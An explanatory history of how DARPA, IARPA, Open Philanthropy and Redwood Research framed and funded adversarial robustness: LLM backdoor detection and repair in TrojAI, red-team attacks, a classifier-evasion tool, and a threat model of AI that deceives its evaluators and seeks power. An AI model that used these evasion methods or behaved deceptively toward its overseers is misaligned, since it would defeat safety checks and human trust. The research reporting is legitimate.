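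Even this narrow task raised a problem of definition. If a model always gets one kind of image wrong, someone may have planted a backdoor, or its developers may just have trained it badly. Adversarial examples cause similar confusion, because a small patch that changes a clean model's answer looks much like a trigger, though nobody tampered with the training. The evaluators trained their test models to high accuracy and made them reasonably robust to adversarial examples so that the planted backdoors would stand out, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

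### Rounds and scores

TrojAI ran as a series of contests. For each round, evaluators led by NIST trained a batch of models for one kind of task and put backdoors in about half of them. They published some of the models as examples and kept the rest hidden on their own machines. Each research team submitted a program to estimate the probability that a given model contained a backdoor, and NIST ran it on the hidden models with no network connection. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which teams outside the programme could also enter.

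The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, software agents that learn by trial and error, and systems for recognising malicious files. The rounds included large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. The evaluators built 19,264 models in all. The 194 large language models make up 1% of that total but take up a quarter of the storage space. Tests of this kind need many models, and large language models, which matter most today, are the most expensive to produce in quantity.

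NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of models, *y* is 1 for a model with a backdoor and 0 for a clean one, and *p* is the probability that the detector gave. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Confident mistakes are penalised heavily. An answer of 0.9 for a clean model gives a loss of 2.3 for that model, and an answer of 0.999 gives 6.9, although both wrongly indicate a backdoor. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and spent much time adjusting their numbers instead of improving their detectors.

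The programme later switched to ROC-AUC (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen model with a backdoor than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Detectors with the same AUC can have very different cross-entropy. In August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19, which is far worse than answering 0.5 every time. In 2024, a detector from the research institute SRI also had an AUC of 0.71, on a different task, but its cross-entropy was 0.65. The first detector's probabilities would seriously mislead a buyer deciding whether to accept a single model. AUC was the better measure for comparing research ideas, but it does not tell a buyer what threshold to use for rejecting a model.

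### How well the detectors worked

The teams settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, a detector computes statistics from a model's parameters and compares them with those of models known to be clean or compromised. This is fast, but it works less well on large models, where a backdoor leaves a proportionally smaller trace. In trigger inversion, a detector searches for a pattern that would force the model to give the same output for many inputs. If a small pattern does this, the model may have a backdoor. The search takes much more computing power and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method.

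The table gives the best trigger-inversion scores that they list for five of the rounds.

| Round | Task of the models | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Detecting objects | 144 | 0.96 |
| February 2024 | Recognising malware's network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
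| April 2024 | Generating text (large language models) | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks. It comes from just 12 models, and both the triggers and the responses they produced were fixed strings of text. The evaluators also included a compromised model in the round only if every backdoor in it worked more than 95% of the time.

Some of the evaluators later tested detectors without that last condition. They ran the leading detector from each of four teams on 12 language models that had been excluded because their backdoors were less reliable. All four detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 in the official round, but on these models their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. This is a serious limitation, because an unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who has many chances to trigger it. In a similar test on models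 that answer questions about a passage, however, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05.

These checks help to explain how Reese and colleagues can report perfect detection in a round of large language models and still call such models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. An attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, so there are far too many possible triggers to search. TrojAI's language-model rounds contained only an introductory sample of such attacks, and its largest models had 9 billion parameters. NIST warns on the leaderboard site that a score applies only to the dataset used in that round and does not indicate how good a detector is in general.

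The teams also had to do considerable work to adapt a detector from one kind of task to another. Many detectors were sensitive to details such as how long the evaluators had trained a model. Shortly before the programme closed in 2025, its manager, Kristopher Reese, told AFCEA that the teams had published a little over 150 papers.

### Removing a backdoor

IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 and added a second task, repair. Throwing away an expensive model because it might contain a backdoor is wasteful, and a method that removes backdoors could be useful even when detection is uncertain. The evaluators scored repairs with a measure they called fidelity:

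$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0} \times \frac{U_1}{U_0}$$

*A* is the attack's success rate and *U* is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, where 0 marks values before the repair and 1 marks values after it. Suppose a backdoor works every time and the model is otherwise 90% accurate. If a repair reduces the backdoor's success rate to 20% and the accuracy to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Unlike GARD's two main metrics, fidelity counts any harm to ordinary performance.

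On image classifiers, SRI's best method scored at least 0.94, while simply pruning the network's weights scored 0.52. Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the backdoors still worked about 66% of the time after its repairs. Another entry cut that rate to about 40%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge that the evaluators used to measure ordinary ability. Guessing would give the same score, since each question has four options.

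Even the 0.52 may overstate success at removing backdoors. The test set included clean models, which have no backdoor to remove, so the evaluators scored them only on how much ability they kept. A program that did nothing would get full marks on those models. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model, or how to be certain that it is gone.

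### Backdoors that nobody planted

TrojAI found that some of the false alarms came from clean models that did have something like a backdoor, which bears directly on how funders classify robustness. For example, a model whose training pictures of cows nearly all contain grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Nobody planted that association, but an attacker who discovers it can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans".

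Weaknesses that come from ordinary training do not fit neatly into a scheme that sorts failures by whether an attacker caused them. They would matter without an attacker, since the model will also make mistakes on ordinary images, such as cows on beaches. They become a security problem when someone exploits them on purpose. Reese and colleagues observe that some of their methods could therefore help to find and fix safety flaws, although IARPA had set out to protect intelligence agencies from sabotage. Other researchers had already placed backdoor detection in both security and safety. Mazeika (2023), which describes a separate detection competition, lists both "security" and "ML Safety" as keywords.

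### After GARD: AIQ and SABER

DARPA's two later programmes divide the subject differently from GARD and from each other.

| | GARD (2019) | AIQ (2024) | SABER (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Defend models against deception | Predict what models can do | Find out how vulnerable military AI is by attacking it |
| Systems | Mainly models for images, sound and video | Openly available models, mainly generative | Military vehicles and drones, with no generative AI |
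| Attacker's access | From almost none to complete | No attacker specified | Varies; the attackers may have to obtain it themselves |
| Natural distribution shift | Excluded | Partly covered, as prediction on untested cases | A condition that an attack has to survive |
| Publication | Mostly unrestricted | Open source encouraged | Needs DARPA's approval |

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) solicitation (2024) asked for mathematical guarantees about the performance of generative AI. DARPA considered existing tests ad hoc, citing as one example the belief that large models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, which later research attributed to poorly chosen scoring methods. AIQ would seek predictions at three levels: how a model will do on a specific problem, how it will do on a whole class of problems, and which model design suits a given class. At the third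 level, a method might have to predict whether Meta's Llama or Microsoft's phi-2 is better at logical reasoning.

At the first level, a method uses a model's results on some problems to predict its results on others, and the predictions should be within 5% of the measured values. Unlike GARD's metrics, this test measures how accurate the predictions are, so a model that gets only 20% of the problems right counts as a success for AIQ if the method predicted about 20%. The aim is to know when to rely on a model, which helps a commander decide whether to use it.

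AIQ thus came closer than GARD to the problem of distribution shift, since it concerned how far test results apply to situations outside the test. But such a guarantee may not hold under attack, because a classifier can do very well on randomly altered images and still be easy for an attacker to fool, as Ford and colleagues' work on noise shows. DARPA did mention attacks in explaining why AIQ was needed, saying that people had found simple prompts that extract a model's training data and that larger models seemed to leak more.

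DARPA kept one of GARD's safeguards by ruling that no organisation could work on both the mathematics and the evaluation. It gave the evaluation work to the software company Kitware, which describes the contract in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). According to the contract database HigherGov, DARPA received 13 bids, and the award is worth up to $3.7 million over three years from May 2025.

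### SABER pays for attacks

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) reversed several of GARD's rules because SABER is meant to develop attacks on military systems. The programme is setting up an AI red team, a group of specialists who imitate an enemy to find weaknesses. DARPA wrote in its answers to applicants' questions (2025) that the programme "is not interested in defense". The red team will report its findings to the systems' developers, but making those systems more robust is outside SABER's scope.

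DARPA started SABER because nobody knew how much the published attacks would matter in a war. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker could see inside the model and control its input exactly. On a battlefield, an attacker has to find a way to get access, and the target may be moving, badly lit or covered in mud. DARPA treated the earlier results as an upper limit on the damage. SABER is in part a late response to Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers.

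The programme consists of two exercises, each with four week-long experiments over nine months. In the first, the red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail in their missions. The solicitation said the red team would get no passwords or model parameters in advance, though DARPA later told applicants it would try different levels of access, from full knowledge to almost none.

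The team may break into computers or interfere with sensors to reach the AI, so SABER includes some of the ordinary cybersecurity that GARD left to other programmes. But the team may not bypass the AI and take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the exercise focused on attacks against the AI. As a result, SABER can measure how much harm those attacks do, but not whether an enemy would find some other attack easier, which is the problem Gilmer and colleagues illustrated with their example of a knocked-down stop sign.

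SABER treats distribution shift more subtly than GARD did. In its notice, reprinted by SAM Daily as *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA acknowledges that researchers had already done significant work on natural shift, and distinguishes such shift from the risk of attack. Natural variation is still part of every experiment, because weather, glare and changing angles may spoil an attack that worked in a laboratory. Fog, for example, can worsen a vehicle's vision but also protect it from an attacker trying to deceive it, and SABER will record the combined effect.

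DARPA will measure the red team's success with this formula:

$$\mathrm{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

*P* is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance, so a lower value means a more damaging attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that DARPA can set for each exercise. The red team's score should exceed the first experiment's result by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

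The red team could reach these targets without doing any more damage. Suppose the three weights are equal and add up to 1, and the first attack leaves the system with 80% of its performance (*P* = 0.8), with *T* and *C* both at 0.6. The score is 1.5, so the final target is 2.1. If *P* stays at 0.8, the team can reach 2.1 by reducing *T* and *C* to about 0.31. Rewarding this may be reasonable, since a cheap, quick attack is a greater danger in practice than an elaborate one. But a 40% rise in the score would not mean that the AI was 40% more vulnerable, and anyone using the results to judge a vehicle would need to see the three numbers separately.

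The rules on who may take part have also changed. Universities did most of the work on GARD, and foreign institutions could apply. Only American organisations that can handle SECRET information may lead a SABER project, and each must have at least three managers who are US citizens with security clearances. University groups can join as subcontractors, but DARPA must approve any publication. Draper had said GARD followed the example of cryptographers, who improve their systems by letting everyone try to break them. SABER deals with particular military systems, for which secrecy is easier to justify, but outside researchers will have less chance to check its conclusions.

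DARPA warned applicants that SABER had a limited budget, and the awards are modest. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and the contract-tracking site BidPulsar lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. Both awards date from 1 February 2026. Kitware (2026), which already had the AIQ evaluation contract, announced another $4 million in May. The three awards total about $12.6 million over two years, whereas DARPA requested $17.2 million for GARD for fiscal 2020 alone.

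The announcements make SABER sound more like GARD than it is. According to the headline about BAE Systems, the company will "help defend" military AI, and Kitware says it will develop techniques to protect against attacks. Neither description is exactly wrong, because the Pentagon can use the findings to decide what to fix or whether to field a system. But SABER itself does not fund any defences, and someone searching for government spending on AI defences could easily count these contracts by mistake.

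If the 24 months began with the February awards, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the second ends in November 2027. DARPA has also issued a smaller call for research on "high assurance" AI systems, with a limit of $2 million per award, according to FedOps.

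## 2020 to 2023: Open Philanthropy funds the same problem as AI safety

While DARPA's GARD teams were testing defences, Open Philanthropy was paying university researchers to study adversarial robustness as part of its work on the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. It made at least sixteen robustness grants totalling $6.2 million. Some recipients also received money from DARPA or IARPA, so their papers offer some evidence of whether a funder's label for the research changed the work.

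### The grants

The largest grant, $1.43 million over three years, went to Aleksander Mądry at MIT. Open Philanthropy described it as support for research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and used the same phrase for at least ten of the others. One of these was Shibani Santurkar's, whose description Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* reproduces. Robin Jia's grant also covered inputs unlike the training data, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. (Good Ventures is a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy and publishes its own records of the grants.)

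Two later Good Ventures grant descriptions omit the phrase: *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, for Chaowei Xiao's 2022 grant, and *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*, for Cihang Xie's second grant. Both grants still came from the budget for potential risks from advanced AI, so the phrase may be missing only because someone else was writing the descriptions.

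| Researcher | Amount | Date and term, where known | Subject | "As a means to improve AI safety" | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry, MIT | $1,430,000 | Three years | Adversarial robustness | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt, University of Washington | $730,000 | Three years | Adversarial robustness | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel, Tübingen | $590,000 | | "Robustness Research" (title) | | Open Philanthropy |
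| Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | After August 2021, three years | Adversarial examples | No | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | Three years | Adversarial robustness | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar, Stanford | $330,792 | August 2021, three years | Adversarial robustness | Yes | Longterm Wiki |
| David Wagner, UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Three years | Adversarial robustness | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
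| Dawn Song, UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Three years | Adversarial robustness | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Three years | Adversarial robustness | Yes | Good Ventures |
| Robin Jia, Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021, three years | Adversarial robustness and distribution shift | Yes | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein, Tübingen | $300,000 | Three years | Adversarial robustness | Yes | Good Ventures |
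| Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January 2021, three years | Adversarial robustness | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Chaowei Xiao, Arizona State | $200,000 | August 2022, three years | Adversarial robustness | No | Good Ventures |
| Xiangyu Zhang, Purdue | $170,000 | | Attacks on language models | No | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | January 2023 | Adversarial robustness | No | Good Ventures |
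| Aditi Raghunathan, UC Berkeley | $87,829 | August 2021 | Adversarial robustness | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| **Total** | **$6,201,648** | | | | |

The total is a little over a third of the $17.2 million that DARPA requested for GARD for fiscal 2020 alone. Most of the grants each supported a single professor's research group. A grant of $330,000 over three years comes to $110,000 a year, and Xie's second grant, of $114,000, was meant to cover the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. When Xiao moved to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, about a year and a half after his award, Good Ventures reported that $180,707 of the $200,000 was still unspent.

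Much of the money went to people who had already shaped the field. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras, whose grants make up 40% of the total, wrote the 2017 paper on adversarial training with two others. Wagner was one of the two security researchers who had broken many methods of detecting adversarial examples. At least at first, Open Philanthropy was paying established robustness researchers to continue their work under the heading of AI safety.

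### What the safety label meant

None of the grant descriptions explains how adversarial robustness would improve AI safety. Open Philanthropy had given a fuller account in 2018, when it gave Stanford $100,000 for machine learning security research by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy wrote that this research examines the worst-case performance of models, and called it a promising way to ensure that they are "doing the right thing" in general. The reasoning appears to be that a model can pass ordinary tests without having learned what its designers meant, and an input chosen to make it fail can reveal this.

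In a list of suggested topics for applicants to its AI Fellowship, Open Philanthropy defined AI alignment as the problem of creating systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems are much more capable than the designers. Under "Reliability", it noted that a deployed model will encounter inputs unlike its training data and inputs designed to manipulate it, and may perform arbitrarily badly on both. DARPA had assigned natural distribution shift to other programmes, but Open Philanthropy treated it and adversarial inputs as part of the same problem.

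Open Philanthropy was especially concerned about reliability failures that cause a system to learn the wrong objective. These failures are probably the best argument for calling robustness an alignment problem, because they can happen without a human attacker. Developers often train one model to score another's behaviour. If the scoring model has blind spots, training can push the other model towards bad behaviour that scores well, much as an attacker searches for inputs that raise a classifier's error. A more robust scoring model would have fewer of these blind spots.

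But it doesn't follow from this argument that research on small changes to photographs will help. Gilmer and colleagues had found in 2018 that methods tuned to the small-change measure did not seem to carry over to other problems. The grant descriptions don't address this. They also give no threat model, exclusions or measure of success, whereas DARPA had published formulas and numerical targets before anyone applied. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a grant description is a short public notice and the grant agreement may have contained more. Still, a researcher whose grant specified only "adversarial robustness" could keep using any attacks and datasets they liked.

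Open Philanthropy also had a reason for its 2018 gift that did not depend on any particular result. It considered Tramèr a very strong student, expected excellent security work to matter for AI safety, and thought that more money in neighbouring areas would move the field in a good direction. It called the gift "a small nudge". The later grants seem to have had the same purpose on a larger scale. Five of them, to Schmidt, Tsipras, Santurkar, Jia and Xie, were for early-career research. If the aim was to bring good researchers closer to people concerned about advanced AI, Open Philanthropy had no need to tell them which attacks to study.

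Open Philanthropy made one small payment for work on a more precisely defined problem, reimbursing Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai $2,351 in technology costs for a study of robustness to "unforeseen adversaries", meaning attacks the defender did not prepare for. When DARPA set up GARD, it complained that adversarial training was weak against such attacks.

### Security research from the same budget

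Open Philanthropy treated safety and security as compatible descriptions of this research. It also recommended $150,000 for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, where Gary McGraw led research on machine learning security. The money was for a taxonomy of known attacks, a study of how a model's representation of its data affects risk, and an architectural risk analysis, which looks for weaknesses in the design of a whole system. Open Philanthropy hoped the work would "help advance the field of machine learning security" and did not mention AI safety as the purpose.

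Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey investigated the Berryville grant as well as those to Mądry, Wagner and Song. The money came from the team for risks from advanced AI, so the work was classified as safety even when the grant description was entirely about security. The work itself also differed somewhat. Berryville was to classify attacks and examine whole systems, which is closer to security engineering, while the university groups mostly studied the model's behaviour. The GARD programme had distinguished between the two kinds of work in almost the same way.

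### One paper with three funders

A paper from February 2020 shows how little the funders' definitions could matter in practice. In its acknowledgements, Tramèr credits a gift from Open Philanthropy, Brendel credits IARPA, and Mądry credits a DARPA contract without naming the programme. The remaining author, Nicholas Carlini, worked at Google.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences that had recently appeared at the main machine learning conferences. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this had made the defences robust, and they got around all thirteen. In most cases they reduced the defended model's accuracy to that of an ordinary baseline. They contacted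 the designers of every defence beforehand, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

One of the defences keeps only the *k* largest values in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values are largest, so the output changes abruptly, and an attacker who tries to calculate how to change the input gets a useless answer. The errors remain but are harder to find by this method. Where such calculations were difficult, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes did better with attacks that only query the model and compare its outputs.

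Other evaluations failed because the attack tried to maximize a loss that was a poor guide to success, so even the input with the highest loss might not have fooled the model. Many designers had also combined their defense with adversarial training and reported that the combination was stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training by itself, because the attack used in training was too weak to find the inputs the model needed to learn from.

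GARD's teams could use only published attacks. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools, so this rule did not deprive anyone of essential methods. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that nobody can automate fitting an attack to a defence. An evaluator who ran a fixed list of published attacks unchanged would have missed many of the faults. It isn't clear whether DARPA would have counted a known method with a new loss function as a new attack.

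The three funders had described their interests differently, yet the paper fits all of them. Every defence in it was claimed to withstand an attacker who can see the whole model and make a limited change to an input, which is the problem Mądry and colleagues had set out in 2017. The motive given in the introduction is the poor record of earlier defences, with no mention of enemies or advanced AI. This is good evidence that one piece of work can satisfy several definitions, but weaker evidence about the later grants, because Tramèr's gift was presumably the one from 2018, which Open Philanthropy had described as support for security research.

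A paper from Mądry's group during his grant period used adversarial examples for a different purpose, to protect people from faked photographs. Someone who finds a photograph online can have an image generator turn it into a convincing fake. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) altered photographs in ways too small to notice, which made the generator produce unrealistic results.

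They did this in two ways. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion first converts a photograph into a compact internal description. The simpler method searches for a small change to the photograph that makes this description resemble that of a plain grey image. The stronger method makes the final output itself resemble grey, which also causes the generator to ignore the user's written instructions. It needs so much memory that Salman and colleagues could work backwards through only a few steps of the process. They compared 60 edits of protected photographs with the same edits of unprotected ones, on a similarity scale where identical images score 1. Random noise of the same strength left the edits fairly similar, at 0.75. The simpler method lowered the score to 0.58 and the stronger one to 0.50.

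In this case the hostile person is using the model, and the adversarial example is the defence. A generator that met DARPA's definition of robustness would ignore the small changes and edit the photograph as instructed, so progress on robustness would defeat the protection. Salman and colleagues proposed that the companies developing generators should take responsibility for the protection, which would give them a reason to keep it working. The timing alone does not show that Open Philanthropy's grant paid for this research. But the research could fall under a broad description such as "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety", whereas it would not have fitted easily with GARD's aim of making models behave correctly under attack.

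### The 2021 request leaves robustness out

Open Philanthropy gave its robustness grants to particular researchers. In October 2021, it invited anyone to apply for alignment research funding, and this time explained its concerns at length. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million per project over at most two years. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the section on risk, feared that AI systems more capable than people would acquire undesirable objectives and use their abilities to gain and keep power.

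They described four ways in which training by human feedback could lead to this:

- People may be unable to judge complicated behaviour well enough to reward the right things.
- A system with bad objectives may deceive the people judging it.
- A system may behave well in training and then, in unfamiliar conditions, skilfully pursue an objective nobody intended. They called this competent misgeneralisation.
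- A system may behave well in training on purpose, so that its developers release it. They called this deceptive misgeneralisation.

Competent misgeneralisation is a narrower kind of distribution shift than robustness researchers usually studied. A classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon has lost its ability to recognise the animal, whereas Beckstead and Bergal were concerned with systems that keep all their abilities in new conditions but use them for the wrong goal. They also used "adversarial" differently from DARPA. In the cases that involve deception, the adversary is the AI system and its targets are its designers.

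Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals on AI alignment had four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (understanding the internal workings of models), and truthful and honest AI. Adversarial robustness was not among them. The closest direction was measuring and forecasting risks, which included misgeneralisation. Under it, applicants could propose new tests of distribution shift, preferably ones on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on the $2,351 study of unforeseen adversaries, co-wrote that direction (abergal (2021), in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*).

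A robustness researcher could still have applied, but would have had to explain how the project would help prevent one of the four failures or otherwise make a loss of human control less likely. Open Philanthropy warned that it would examine these explanations critically. Someone proposing a better defence for image classifiers would probably have found it hard to give a convincing one.

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* put the awards at $14.5 million. The total later rose to $16.6 million, according to Good Ventures' page of the same title. That is more than two and a half times the total for all sixteen robustness grants. Of the 24 researchers on the updated list, eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability and two on measurement, and one was listed under "Other". The list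 includes none of the fourteen people in the table of robustness grants.

Open Philanthropy remained interested in robustness research, which it was already funding separately, and it made further grants to Xiao and Xie after the awards. But when it set out its view of alignment in full and chose research to match, robustness to attack was not one of the priorities. The phrase "as a means to improve AI safety" therefore looks more like a broad hope than a conclusion drawn from the same analysis.

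### Redwood Research trains a filter for injuries

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to connect the two more directly. It wanted to use adversarial training to stop a language model from ever producing one chosen kind of output. Redwood itself paid for the work. Paul Christiano had proposed the project, and the team discussed it with Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the human feedback direction in Open Philanthropy's 2021 request.

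Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, defined a high-stakes setting as one where a single failure could be catastrophic. The failure might come from an attacker, unfamiliar conditions or a rare event missing from the training data. This is a safety framing because the cause of the failure doesn't matter. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. Their system received three sentences of a story and had to add another without introducing an injury to any character. A model trained on fan fiction wrote possible continuations, and a classifier rejected those it classified as injurious. An injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophic failure.

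The attacker could write any text at all, with no limit on how far it departed from an existing story. No program could reliably decide what counts as an injury, so people had to judge every example. The team started with 166,210 labelled story fragments and then carried out three rounds of attack, training the classifier on the results of each:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 fragments by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score as less than 5% likely to be one.
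2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the successful attacks, and the team kept only paraphrases that still got past the classifier. This gave 12,514 fragments.
3. Contractors used a tool to rewrite 4,904 more. It highlighted the words that most affected the score, and offered replacements for any word in order of how much they would lower it.

Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the uncertainty on the 44-minute figure runs from 31 to 67. The injuries that got past the final classifier also seemed less blatant. The worst example in a small sample against the original classifier was a remark that a character had only one hand left. The worst against the final classifier described a woman in the afterlife seeing her father there,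 which implies only that he had died.

On ordinary stories, however, adversarial training made no measurable difference. In a test of 100,033 fragments, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The filter rejected any continuation with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, including around a quarter of the harmless ones. These rejections did little harm because the story model could generate another continuation, and human judges found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones. A system that has to answer a particular question might have fewer acceptable alternatives.

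### Redwood's reassessment

Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, published a much less favourable account four months later (dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*). The team had hoped to eliminate injuries as far as anyone could tell, but fell "well short of that target". Redwood Research also regretted the tone of its original announcement, which had given a misleading impression of success.

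After the team published the paper, one member spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by a string of irrelevant phrases about patrol vehicles. The classifier's estimated probability of an injury was 0.10%, low enough to pass even the strict filter.

Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement was not general. The classifier may have learned to recognise signs that a contractor had worked on a text, and become more likely to flag only those texts. The team had updated it just once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could reuse the same trick. Contractors were also told to get the lowest score they could, which led them to borderline injuries, so the classifier got few examples of the blatant failures that mattered most. Like GARD's scores, the doubling of attack time depended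 on which attacks people had tried, so it meant less than it seemed to.

Ziegler mainly criticised the task. The small classifier, with 304 million parameters, often failed because it did not recognise that a passage described an injury. He called this "a capability failure, not an intent alignment failure", since even a model aligned with its developers' intent could make the same mistake. A larger model would have improved the results without teaching researchers much about alignment. He wanted to study catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI system breaking into the data centre where it runs and feeding its operators false information. A system should be able to avoid these easily, because it only has to refrain from causing them.

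He suggested counting only vividly described injuries, and training the story model itself to avoid them instead of adding a filter. A weak model would then hardly ever fail, because it could write a vivid injury only by chance. A model able to write one on purpose should be able to learn not to. Redwood remained optimistic about adversarial training and moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) later made a similar distinction between mistakes and "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a forbidden goal.

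By Ziegler's criterion, most of the research in the table of grants would not count as alignment research either, because an image classifier fooled by a small change is also making a mistake. Such mistakes still matter. Someone who gets a forbidden text past a filter has succeeded, whatever the reason the filter failed, and DARPA would have counted the exploding eyes as a successful attack. Ziegler could set these failures aside only because he was asking what a model would try to do and expected more capable models to make fewer such mistakes.

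## 2021 to 2024: Robustness as a branch of safety research and the joint programme with the US National Science Foundation

Ziegler's criterion would have left most adversarial robustness research outside alignment. A year earlier, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had proposed a broader field of safety research, with alignment and robustness as two of its four branches. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) joined Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in a grant programme based on a similar idea of safety. The programme covered rare and unexpected events but excluded research on attackers.

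### The four branches

Hendrycks and colleagues divided machine learning safety into four problems:

- Robustness means withstanding hazards. These include attackers, unusual situations and "Black Swans", which are rare events with very large effects.
- Monitoring means noticing hazards, for example by detecting malicious use or finding abilities that a model's developers didn't know it had.
- Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
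- Systemic safety means reducing dangers in a model's surroundings, for example by using machine learning to defend computer networks.

Robustness had two parts. One concerned extreme events such as the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Ordinary objects cause similar problems on a smaller scale, in a great many situations that are each rare. For example, a driverless car should ignore a stop sign printed on a shirt, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.

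The other part was adversarial attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to spend less time on small changes to images and more on attacks that people can see or that defenders have not foreseen. They classified backdoors under monitoring, because a backdoor is a hidden function that someone has to find. DARPA had planned to cover both kinds of attack in GARD.

### Why put attacks and accidents together?

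The grouping follows from a way of calculating risk that Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside set out in a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

The 2021 paper explains the idea with a wet floor. A fan dries the floor and reduces the hazard. A warning sign reduces exposure, because people walk around the water. Young adults are less vulnerable than the elderly, because a fall does them less harm. Robustness corresponds to lower vulnerability, and the formula is the same whether someone spilled the water by accident or on purpose.

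Hendrycks and colleagues also thought that work on robustness to attacks might help with robustness to unusual events, and vice versa, though they wrote only that it "may also be possible to unify" the two areas. A model that can handle the worst conditions an attacker creates may also cope better with the worst that occur by chance. An attacker might also cause an unusual event, or wait for one and then strike.

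Their further reason, related to advanced AI, was the need for robust scoring models. That need is also the strongest argument for Open Philanthropy's early grants.

The formula treats exposure and vulnerability as separate quantities, but an attacker connects them by seeking out the inputs on which a model fails. DARPA had excluded noise from GARD for much the same reason.

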